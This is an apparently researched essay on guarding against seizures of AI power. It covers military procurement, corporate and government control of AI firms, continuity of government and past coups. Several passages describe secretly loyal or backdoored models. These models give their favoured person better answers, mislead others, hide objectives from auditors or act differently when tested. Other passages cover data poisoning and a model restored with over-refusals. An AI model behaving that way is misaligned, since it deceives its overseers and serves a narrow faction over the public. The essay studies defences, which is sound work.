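Denying an ability to everyone works only if nobody can get around the restrictions. If one person can, the ban gives that person exclusive access. Hacking is especially hard to restrict, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same work as finding it to exploit it. Forethought wants several parties to monitor even defensive use.

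### Buying military AI from several suppliers

An army that buys all its robots from one company gives whoever controls that company a chance to control the army. Suppose instead that five suppliers each provide a fifth of the robots, that each has an independent 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty in its robots, and that a coup requires three fifths of them. Even if every hidden loyalty is to the same person, the chance that enough robots are disloyal is about 0.1%, compared with 5% with a single supplier.

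This could backfire if a coup needs far fewer robots. Davidson thought a tenth of them might be enough if the rest did nothing. Each of the five suppliers would then have twice as many as a coup needs, and the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal is 23%. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal robots, or people with other weapons, can stop the disloyal ones.

Forethought suggests a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, built as ordinary fixed code so that it doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. Like any kill switch, it would let an enemy who captures it disarm the country. Forethought also proposes dividing command, either by giving each junior officer control of a small group of robots, so that a general has to persuade many people, or by requiring several officials to approve orders to a large group.

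Contracts with several suppliers achieve little if everyone uses the same product. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most officers rely on the best one. Plotters hack it and have it tell these officers that the coup already has broad support. Plotters in past coups seized radio stations for the same purpose. An army could prevent this by assigning different advisers to different units, though some units would get a worse one.

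### A loyalty planted before the copies go out

Sharing a model among ten agencies does not help if the model is secretly loyal to one person, because all ten copies would have the same loyalty. The model could restore that person's exclusive access by working at full strength for them while giving everyone else slightly worse answers, or by misleading their opponents.

Undisclosed favouritism has already appeared in a public AI product. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025, the chatbot Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Grok's developer, xAI, said this was unintended, which may well be true.

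Rival developers can help expose a loyalty planted in an AI model, because one plotter is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests giving the same problem to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and having them check one another's work. This works only if no company is far ahead, since a much weaker model may not understand what it is checking. Honest models also often disagree, so a model that gives biased advice only occasionally could go unnoticed.

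The same essay points out that a secretly loyal model must be loyal to somebody, so auditors can test the model for loyalty to each person on a list of suspects. It counts about 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and company executives, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. Testing 2,000 names in 100 situations each would take 200,000 conversations, which a large AI company could easily afford. The tests would still miss a loyalty to someone who isn't on the list, or one that stays hidden whenever the model detects a test.

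### How well auditors find hidden aims

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of such audits in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

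Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and very few teams. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

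The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write the openings of many different texts, which the suspect model then continued outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examine the model's internal calculations helped with some versions but did worse overall. One meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%, because the model began confessing to faults it didn't have.

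The auditing agent's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained to behave this way. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then been trained more strictly not to confess. With that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Someone planting a real loyalty would presumably choose the methods that are hardest to detect, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and newer models should investigate better.

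In a more discouraging experiment in 2026, Lamerton and Roger gave small open-weight models loyalties that operated only in specific conditions. Auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't tell them from normal ones under realistic conditions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Direct questioning never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

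Auditors therefore need much more access than a chat window provides. Forethought's coups report recommends giving them the weights, the training data and the code, along with a record of who changed the code. This makes the weights harder to protect, because every outside auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. Auditors could work inside the developer's secure systems instead, but they would then rely on systems that belong to the people they are investigating.

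Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that auditing the finished model will eventually not be enough. It recommends that developers keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data, so that auditors can search the data for the cause of a loyalty as well as test the model for signs of one. Developers must also prevent anyone from swapping the audited model for another, which, according to the note, they probably could not yet do reliably in January 2026. They might also have to keep the details of their audits from most staff, since a plotter who knows the tests can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

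### Suppliers with the same upstream model

Suppliers are not independent if they all build on the same AI. If all five military robot suppliers use one developer's model to write their software, that developer could corrupt all the robots. A 5% chance that the developer is disloyal then becomes a 5% chance that all the robots are, which is about 40 times the risk of roughly 0.1% with independent suppliers. Forethought therefore wants models from several AI developers to be used in both designing and operating military systems.

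In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a scenario in which AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies by late 2028, and Chinese spies corrupt the training data of a popular coding model. The model then adds subtle flaws to American software, but rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. The developer notices after nine months. By then, banks, arms makers and government agencies have used the model, and nobody can tell which of their recent code is safe.

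Suppliers can share an upstream weakness in other ways:

- They may fine-tune the same open-weight model, and the fine-tuning may not remove a loyalty that is already there.
- They may train on text that another company's model wrote. Researchers have found that some traits pass to the new model this way even after filtering.
- They may collect training data from the same public websites. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents could plant a simple hidden trigger in models of very different sizes.
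- They may use the same AI system to monitor or audit their products, in which case one corrupted monitor could clear them all.

A single project would still have this weakness if it let many companies fine-tune and sell its models. Customers could choose among dozens of sellers and negotiate a good price, but every product would come from one initial training run.

Buyers should therefore ask each supplier which models it starts from and which ones write its code, produce its training data and test the result. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so an army that wants both the best AI and fully independent suppliers may have only three or four to choose from. It could add suppliers by accepting older or smaller models for some tasks, such as checking orders or operating the off-switch, where a different origin may matter more than the highest ability.

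## Company boards, controlling shares and government orders

At most frontier AI companies, a few people have the legal right to decide what the company does. Someone who gains that right can order staff to hand over the weights, alter the model or shut it down, without breaking into anything. Two American disputes in 2026 showed that a government can sometimes do much the same without owning any shares.

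### Owning a company and controlling it

In a company with one kind of share, a controlling stake costs about half of what the company is worth. Many technology founders issue several kinds, so they can sell most of the company and still outvote the buyers. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the stock and has 61% of the votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit owns 26% of the stock and appoints every director.

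OpenAI's arrangement rests on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who wouldn't be surprised if the company asked to change the agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

Anthropic has separated control from ownership more completely. The shares that control it have no claim on its profits.

| Shares | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
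|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| Class F (a single share) | Seven co-founders, through a company they own | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Class A | The public and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
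| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), this structure has been in force since the company went public in November. The seven founders decide by majority how to use their share, so any four are enough, as Wise points out. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company published its final prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority. If they also choose directors by majority, three trustees and four founders could together pick the whole board.

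Those seven people would then control a company worth about $1.6 trillion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed the next day at $88.91.

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic and have no general vote. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, their shares normally become Class A shares, but the founders can outvote all the Class A shares combined. Suppliers have some influence through their contracts, which set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

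### What two shares would cost a government

Porcaro argues that this structure could let the American government take over Anthropic cheaply. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and then choose the directors. At Anthropic it would need only the Class T and Class F shares. Porcaro expects a court to put some value on control, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic then hoped to go public. American courts generally base compensation on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain, which would help keep the price down.

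The other shareholders could also ask for compensation, but Porcaro thinks their case may be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put its stated mission ahead of profit, and its prospectus warns that the trust may act against investors' financial interests. Investors who accepted those terms would have a harder time objecting if someone else took over the trust's powers.

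Porcaro concedes that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, a court might be sceptical of such an unusual seizure, and a president who acted alone might need approval from Congress. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. A court could return Anthropic's shares in the same way, but it couldn't recall copies of the weights that officials had made in the meantime.

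Porcaro says a seizure may be unlikely soon, which seems right. The low price still matters, because Congress controls spending. A president who wanted $1.6 trillion would have to ask Congress for it publicly, whereas a few billion might be available in existing budgets. In the earlier inequality, *K* falls and *V* stays the same.

A company could lower *V* by writing into its charter that the special shares lose their votes if anyone takes them by force. Control would then pass to the ordinary shareholders, and the government would have to buy about half of their votes at the market price to gain control. Congress could still override the charter, though, and a government that mainly wanted the model could seize the weights and the data centres instead.

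### Two holders or two targets

Dividing control between the trust and the founders protects the company only if each share is worth little without the other. If someone trying to seize control has an independent 10% chance of winning over each holder, the chance of winning over both is 1%, but the chance of winning over at least one is 19%.

Someone who seized only the founders' share could choose three directors and block anything that needs a shareholder vote, such as a merger. They could use these powers for obstruction or blackmail, but they wouldn't control the board.

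The trust's shares are more valuable to capture, because four of the seven directors can dismiss the chief executive. But Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so someone who captured only the trustees might be sure of just three. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. So for now, each of the two holders provides some protection against the capture of the other.

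That protection may not last. Mowshowitz also finds that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left, which would turn two partial targets into one complete target. A captor could also hold the trust for a long time. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose who fills the seats, so three corrupt trustees could presumably replace the others within a year, and would only have to give a board committee advance notice.

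With one seat empty, the trust has four trustees, so a captor needs three to control it but only two to deadlock it. If each trustee has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the risk of control is 0.4% and the risk of deadlock is 5%. Filling the empty seat would raise the risk of control to 0.9% but cut the risk of deadlock to 0.9%, which seems worthwhile.

These figures apply to bribery and blackmail. A government seizing the company could take both shares with the same order, so having two holders would barely make the seizure harder.

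### When OpenAI's staff overruled its board

Legal control of a company gives little power if nobody obeys those who hold it. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

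By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

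The directors still had their votes, but they lost because they were about to control a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees was probably as important as the employees' anger. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's models on its own cloud and had rights to the technology, so people who moved there could have continued much the same work. The offer also meant that nobody had to fear quitting alone.

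However, staff are not a dependable safeguard. In this case they defeated a board whose job included restraining the chief executive. They also had a financial reason to want stability, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff can threaten to leave to protect whoever they prefer, including the person attempting the seizure.

Automation would weaken this limit. Suppose people do all the work at a company worth 100 to a captor, and 90% of them walk out after a seizure. If the company's value falls in proportion, the captor is left with 10. If AI systems do 90% of the work, the same walkout removes only 9% of it and leaves the captor with 91. AI systems can't leave for another company, and someone who controls fine-tuning can try to train away any tendency to refuse orders. A captor would still need people to maintain the machines, but a few dozen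 loyal people might be enough.

AI companies intend to automate much of this work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. A company could preserve some of the staff's power by requiring human employees to carry out certain steps, such as decrypting the weights or starting a training run, even after AI could do them faster. This would cause some delay, and those employees would become more attractive targets for a bribe.

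### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

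After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) dates this to March 2026, though another account puts it in February. Officials normally reserve the label for foreign adversaries, and this was the first time they had publicly applied it to an American company, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in their Pentagon work. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products throughout the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

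Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could cause military operations to fail, and he and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government was punishing it for its views.

The company had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models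 might shut down unexpectedly during an important operation. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

The majority's concern is reasonable for a buyer, since no army wants weapons that depend on a supplier's permission. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by cancelling the contract and buying from someone else. Its measures went much further, and Anthropic says they cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A government that can impose such losses doesn't need to take control of a company's board, because it can make refusal too expensive. Anthropic's directors did not give in, at least in public.

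### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A few months after the designation, the government used a different power. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports, citing an American official, that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

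The department relied on export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to other countries and can also apply when a foreigner gets access to it within the United States. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its customers by nationality that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

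Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

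A senior official told Lawrence (2026) that Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the export controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The original finding came from Amazon researchers, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Amazon therefore helped cause the shutdown of a company in which it has a large stake but no general vote, though there is no evidence that it meant to.

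Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic had described models of this class as exceptionally dangerous, then defended itself by saying that other models could do what the demonstration showed. Both statements can be true, because a model may have dangerous abilities that one weak demonstration doesn't show. But the government had been in a bitter dispute with the company for months and put no evidence in its letter, so outsiders couldn't rule out a political motive either.

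After two weeks of negotiation, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem Amazon had found. Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day. The new safeguards sent some questions about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users complained that the restored model refused harmless biology questions and restricted ordinary coding.

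The interruption did limited damage because customers had alternatives. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, as did comparable models from rivals, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the American government could have issued a similar order to OpenAI. It required OpenAI's next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to go through a preview before their wider release in July. Mishcon de Reya notes that no British model could compete with Fable 5, so a British company that wanted to avoid the risk of an American order would have had to accept a weaker system.

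When access returned, selected government bodies could use Mythos 5 for about four days before the public could. Nobody seems to have abused this, and four days is very little time. But Forethought identifies exclusive access as a risk factor for a coup, and an ordinary export order was enough to create such access here.

### An order to every key holder

Dividing a key among several organisations does little against a government that can order all of them to cooperate. If five American companies each hold a share of the key to a model's weights, the US government can order all five to hand over their shares at once. In the beta-factor model, a lawful order is a common cause that affects every holder, so even requiring all five shares to use the key would not protect against it.

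Holders could refuse an order and go to court, but refusal is less effective when the threshold is low. Suppose each holder has an independent 30% chance of resisting the order until a judge rules.

| Arrangement | Refusals needed to stop the order | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 30% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 16% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 47% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 83% |

A 3-of-5 rule is therefore worse than a single holder here, because the government can ignore the two most stubborn organisations. A 5-of-5 rule does best, but it has the high risk of accidental loss described earlier. Holders could make resistance more likely by agreeing in advance that none will comply with a disputed order until a court has reviewed it, but they might not keep that agreement if refusal meant prison.

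Key holders would not have helped against the June order, because the government wanted to stop the service and needed only Anthropic's compliance to do it. Keeping a model available against its home government's wishes requires a separate operator abroad with its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it.

### Holders in several countries

Placing key holders in different countries gives protection if no government can reach enough of them to collect the required shares or to block everyone else. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that means at most two holders in any one country, and under a 5-of-9 rule, at most four. A 4-of-5 rule would need five countries, because any two holders can block the other three.

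As in MacAskill's plan, foreign key shares protect a stored model but not a running one. The June order forbade access by any foreign national, and a later order could also make the arrangement illegal by forbidding American companies to send key shares abroad or accept them from foreigners. Governments would have to settle this by treaty beforehand, and a treaty that the United States could easily leave would give the other countries little security.

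A foreign operator with a complete copy of the model would be a better defence against a shutdown, but each copy is another target for thieves. That risk might be worth taking for a model that hospitals and banks use every day, but not for one that can design weapons.

### Courts and a fixed procedure

Court review needs no new technology or treaty, and it has already had some effect. Judge Lin blocked a presidential ban, and the government did not override the appeals process. But the main rulings came in August and September, about half a year after the designation, while the June dispute ended through negotiation in 19 days. A small group that has seized a model may need only a few weeks to use it, so court rulings could come too late.

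Judges could reduce this delay by freezing an order while they consider it. Mishcon de Reya reports that by mid-June a federal judge had already done something similar in the Pentagon dispute, ruling that the government could not enforce its directive. But a freeze also has risks. If a model really were helping people attack hospitals, leaving it running for two weeks until a hearing would be worse than a mistaken shutdown.

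A statute could address both problems by specifying what an emergency order must contain and how long it can last. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Fable's Return and Fallout* also asks for predictable rules, and warns that heavy intervention could leave only a few approved models.

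A law could let officials suspend a model at once, require them to give a judge their evidence within three days, and end the suspension after 14 days unless the judge renewed it. Under such a law, the June order would have expired on June 26 without a renewal. The law could also forbid the government to keep using a model it had withdrawn from everyone else, except to test it. That would remove much of the gain from issuing a false emergency order and still let officials stop a dangerous model.

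But a statute also strengthens a government that follows its steps in bad faith. An official who now relies on a doubtful reading of export law would have an explicit power to switch models off, and judges might be less willing to question how it is used. The rules would be of little use if a president could dismiss the people who apply them or ignored the courts.

### Investors around the world

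The philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes to make a seizure politically damaging by giving many powerful people a reason to oppose it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more publicly traded companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. Any one country might own up to 20%. The companies would adopt the legal protections that multinationals use against expropriation, and would place many of their data centres abroad. The host government would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

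Bostrom relies on property rights because they already exist and many people have a stake in them. An American senator whose pension includes shares in the company has a reason to oppose its seizure, as does a foreign government whose investment fund owns 5% of it. Rival states also have less reason to fear the project if they share in its profits and votes. A purely American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population, and under the theory of limited stakes discussed earlier, some of those left out might try to sabotage or seize it.

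The host government could still block products, halt the development of new models and require the company to fill government orders first. Bostrom admits that investors could reasonably fear de facto expropriation. American arms makers reduce that risk by lobbying and putting factories in important political districts. But an AGI company would employ few people for its size, might be blamed for mass unemployment, and could earn enormous profits that politicians would want to take. Foreign governments could respond to a broken promise by seizing data centres in their own territory, but Bostrom regards this as a last resort.

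The disputes of 2026 are a weak test of his idea, since Anthropic was not yet a public company. Amazon and Google were already large investors, but they did not prevent the designation or the June order. Perhaps millions of small shareholders would have more political influence. But a president who expected to gain lasting control of the country would probably not worry much about a fall in share prices.

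Anthropic's public offering moved its ownership closer to Bostrom's model. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the new owners are a minority in every general vote. The seizure Porcaro describes would also leave their shares and their claim on profits in place, so they would have less reason to fight it than investors who were about to lose everything.

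Bostrom says that votes should ideally be as widely spread as profits, but his illustration includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If one share in a thousand were a founder share and the rest had one vote each, the founder shares would carry just over half the votes, and their owners would be as tempting a target as Anthropic's founders are now.

A company with only ordinary voting shares would avoid this, and a government would have to buy about half of it to get control. But anyone else with enough money could buy control too. At Anthropic's November price, half the company would cost roughly $800 billion, which hardly any buyer except a large state could afford. Bostrom's limit of 20% per country would stop such a state from buying control openly, but regulators would also have to find out who really owned the shares held through funds and shell companies.

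## Continuity of government when control of AI is contested

A rule that an AI system must obey the lawful government works only if everyone agrees which government is lawful. During a coup, after an attack on the capital or after a disputed election, two people may both claim to lead a country and send conflicting orders to the same systems. Governments prepare for such moments with continuity-of-government arrangements, which keep lawful authority working when leaders or buildings are lost or captured. Although designed for wars and assassinations, these arrangements also affect what someone gains by seizing a leader who commands AI.

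### Making a leader less worth attacking

An attacker can kill a leader, cut the leader off from everyone else, or send false orders in the leader's name. Five standard tools reduce what the attacker gains, though none works equally well against all three.

| Tool | If someone kills the leader | If someone isolates the leader | If someone impersonates the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered succession | A known person takes over at once | Helps only if somebody can lawfully declare the leader unable to act | No help |
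| Authority delegated in advance | Commanders can still respond | Commanders can still respond | Can make things worse, because a false report of the leader's death may trigger it |
| Dispersed deputies | One attack can't reach them all | A deputy elsewhere can raise the alarm | A deputy can contradict the false order |
| Alternate sites | Staff can work from another building | A second set of communications may still work | Staff can check the order over another line |
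| Rules for refilling a legislature | Killing members too doesn't stop it from voting | Little help unless members can meet remotely | No help |

In the United States, the vice president is first in the line of succession, followed by the Speaker of the House and then the president pro tempore of the Senate, who is by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator. The heads of the cabinet departments come next, in the order in which Congress created the departments. The Continuity of Government Commission, which two Washington think tanks set up after the attacks of September 2001, published *Preserving Our Institutions* in 2009. The report points out that all these people live and work in Washington, so a single nuclear or biological attack there could kill the whole line in a common-cause failure.

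The commission proposed four or five new offices for experienced people outside Washington, such as former presidents or secretaries of state. These officials would come last in the line of presidential succession and receive security briefings at least once a month. Harry Truman learned about the atomic bomb project only after Franklin Roosevelt died and Truman became president. A successor who had never heard of the government's most powerful AI system would depend on whoever was already running it.

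The commission also wanted to remove the two congressional leaders from the line of succession. They may belong to the opposing party, so someone who killed the president and vice president could change which party governs. The killer would gain much less if the successor came from the president's own party.

In April 2026 a gunman tried to attack President Trump at the White House correspondents' dinner (Bogage and Pamuk). The vice president and the Speaker were there too. Ornstein and Marshall, in *Our Perilous Succession Process*, write that the only person in the line of succession who stayed away was Charles Grassley, the 92-year-old president pro tempore. The White House said it had not named a designated survivor, a successor who deliberately stays elsewhere, because several cabinet members in the line were also absent (the Washington Examiner's *WHCA shooting exposes concerns over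 line of succession, Cabinet presence*). On either account, Grassley would have been next if the president, vice president and Speaker had all died. Congress has not enacted the commission's main recommendations, or those of a second commission that reported in 2022.

### Refilling a legislature

The House of Representatives is easier to disable than the Senate. Governors in all but five states can appoint temporary senators (Bordewich, *Keep the Government Running*, 2026), but only elected members can sit in the House. If more than 100 House seats fall vacant, federal law requires special elections within 49 days. Some state officials doubt that they could hold them that fast (Roll Call, *‘What happens if we do die?’*, 2026). In a government survey, 15 of the 27 state election officials who responded did not know the law existed (Roll Call, *‘Eye-opening, to say the least’*, 2024).

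In 2005, the House adopted a stopgap rule that lets it base its quorum, the number of members who must be present to do business, on only the members still able to attend after a catastrophe. An attacker therefore gains less by stopping the House from working, but more by choosing which members survive. If only ten were left, six could in effect choose the president. Their votes might be enough to elect a new Speaker, who could then use a provision known as bumping to displace a cabinet member acting as president. In *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress*, the commission's co-chair, Shalala (2022), called the quorum rule "both unconstitutional and unwise" and urged its repeal.

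Shalala's commission would instead have each member draw up a list of temporary replacements to serve until a special election. Suppose one party leads the House by 220 seats to 215. Killing six of its members would hand control to the other party for weeks or months. If their replacements came from their own lists, the balance would hardly change, so the killer would gain almost nothing. But the plan requires a constitutional amendment, which Congress has not passed.

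### More people who can claim command

Every arrangement that lets someone take over also lets that person claim that the conditions for doing so have been met. President Eisenhower's advance delegation of nuclear authority shows how hard it is to limit such a power. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the orders, which covered the commanders of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. Commanders had this authority only in a major attack, and only until they could communicate with the president or with someone "empowered to act in his stead".

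Eisenhower worried that loose wording would give commanders too much licence, so he tightened the drafts and told the deputy defence secretary to make sure the commanders all understood them the same way. The instructions still left a great deal to judgement. They did not always require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons first, so a conventional Soviet invasion of West Germany could have met their conditions. If each of seven commanders had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the conditions applied, the chance of at least one doing so would have been almost 7%.

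Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and the public did not learn that the instructions existed until the early 1980s. Secrecy kept the allies from objecting, but it also removed much of the deterrent benefit, because a Soviet planner who didn't know about the delegation could still have believed that killing the president would prevent retaliation. The risk that a commander would act mistakenly was the same whether or not the Soviets knew.

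Emergency powers have a similar weakness, because the person who gains from them often decides whether there is an emergency.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. They cut his telephones and took control of his nuclear briefcase, the device through which he could authorise a launch. The next morning Vice President Gennady Yanayev announced that he was taking over because Gorbachev was too ill to govern. The claim was false, but the constitution would have allowed the transfer if it had been true. The plotters had isolated Gorbachev so that they could invoke this rule of succession. Although such a rule protects a leader from outsiders, it can give the leader's deputy a reason to join a plot.

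The briefcase gave the plotters less power than it might seem, because it was one part of a chain that also involved the military's General Staff. The defence minister, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase too. Experts still disagree about whether the plotters could have ordered a launch without Gorbachev. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, later reported that the heads of the rocket forces, air force and navy had agreed to ignore any such order from them.

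The plotters needed to control Moscow, where nuclear weapons were useless. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, claimed command of Soviet forces on Russian territory, so soldiers had to choose between two sets of orders. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. The dispersal of nuclear controls may have made the briefcase less valuable, but armed units' refusal to follow orders did far more to defeat the coup.

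### Ankara, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers seized the state broadcaster, TRT, in Ankara and made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken power. In earlier coups, such an announcement could persuade the rest of the army that the coup had succeeded. But Turkey now had many private channels, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan soon appeared on one of them, CNN Türk, by video call on a journalist's phone. He asked people to go out into the streets, and many did. Soldiers later entered that studio too, but his message had already been broadcast.

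Seizing state television was worth much less to Turkey's coup plotters in 2016 than it would have been when TRT was the only broadcaster. This protection came from a competitive media market and mobile phones, which nobody had designed for that purpose. It also helped a great deal that most senior commanders stayed out of the plot and that the head of the First Army publicly opposed it. Around 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

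A government should not rely on a video broadcast to prove who is in charge, because anyone can now produce a convincing video of a president. An army that receives two contradictory broadcasts needs signed messages and more than one way to check them. A failed coup can also leave a leader with emergency powers. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, Erdoğan's government ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees.

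### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 10:23 pm on 3 December 2024, citing "anti-state forces plotting rebellion" (*What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024)). The constitution requires the cabinet to review such a declaration, and the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members, at least 151, ask for it (Reuters, *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*).

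The cabinet's review did not stop Yoon. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called 11 members to his office shortly before the announcement, and several later testified that he had just told them what he was going to do. Nine others got no call or learned of the meeting too late. A president who appoints the reviewers and controls the timetable can use a review just to inform them of a decision he has already made.

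The assembly was harder to bypass. The colonel who led special forces into its building said he had orders to prevent more than 150 members from gathering, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), although Yoon denied meaning to stop the vote. By the time 190 members had gathered in the hall, special forces had reached the compound by helicopter. To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* describes soldiers smashing windows to get in while staff blocked the doors with boxes, tables and chairs. At 1:03 am, two hours and forty minutes after the declaration, the members voted 190–0 to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and at 4:29 am Yoon said he would comply (Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*).

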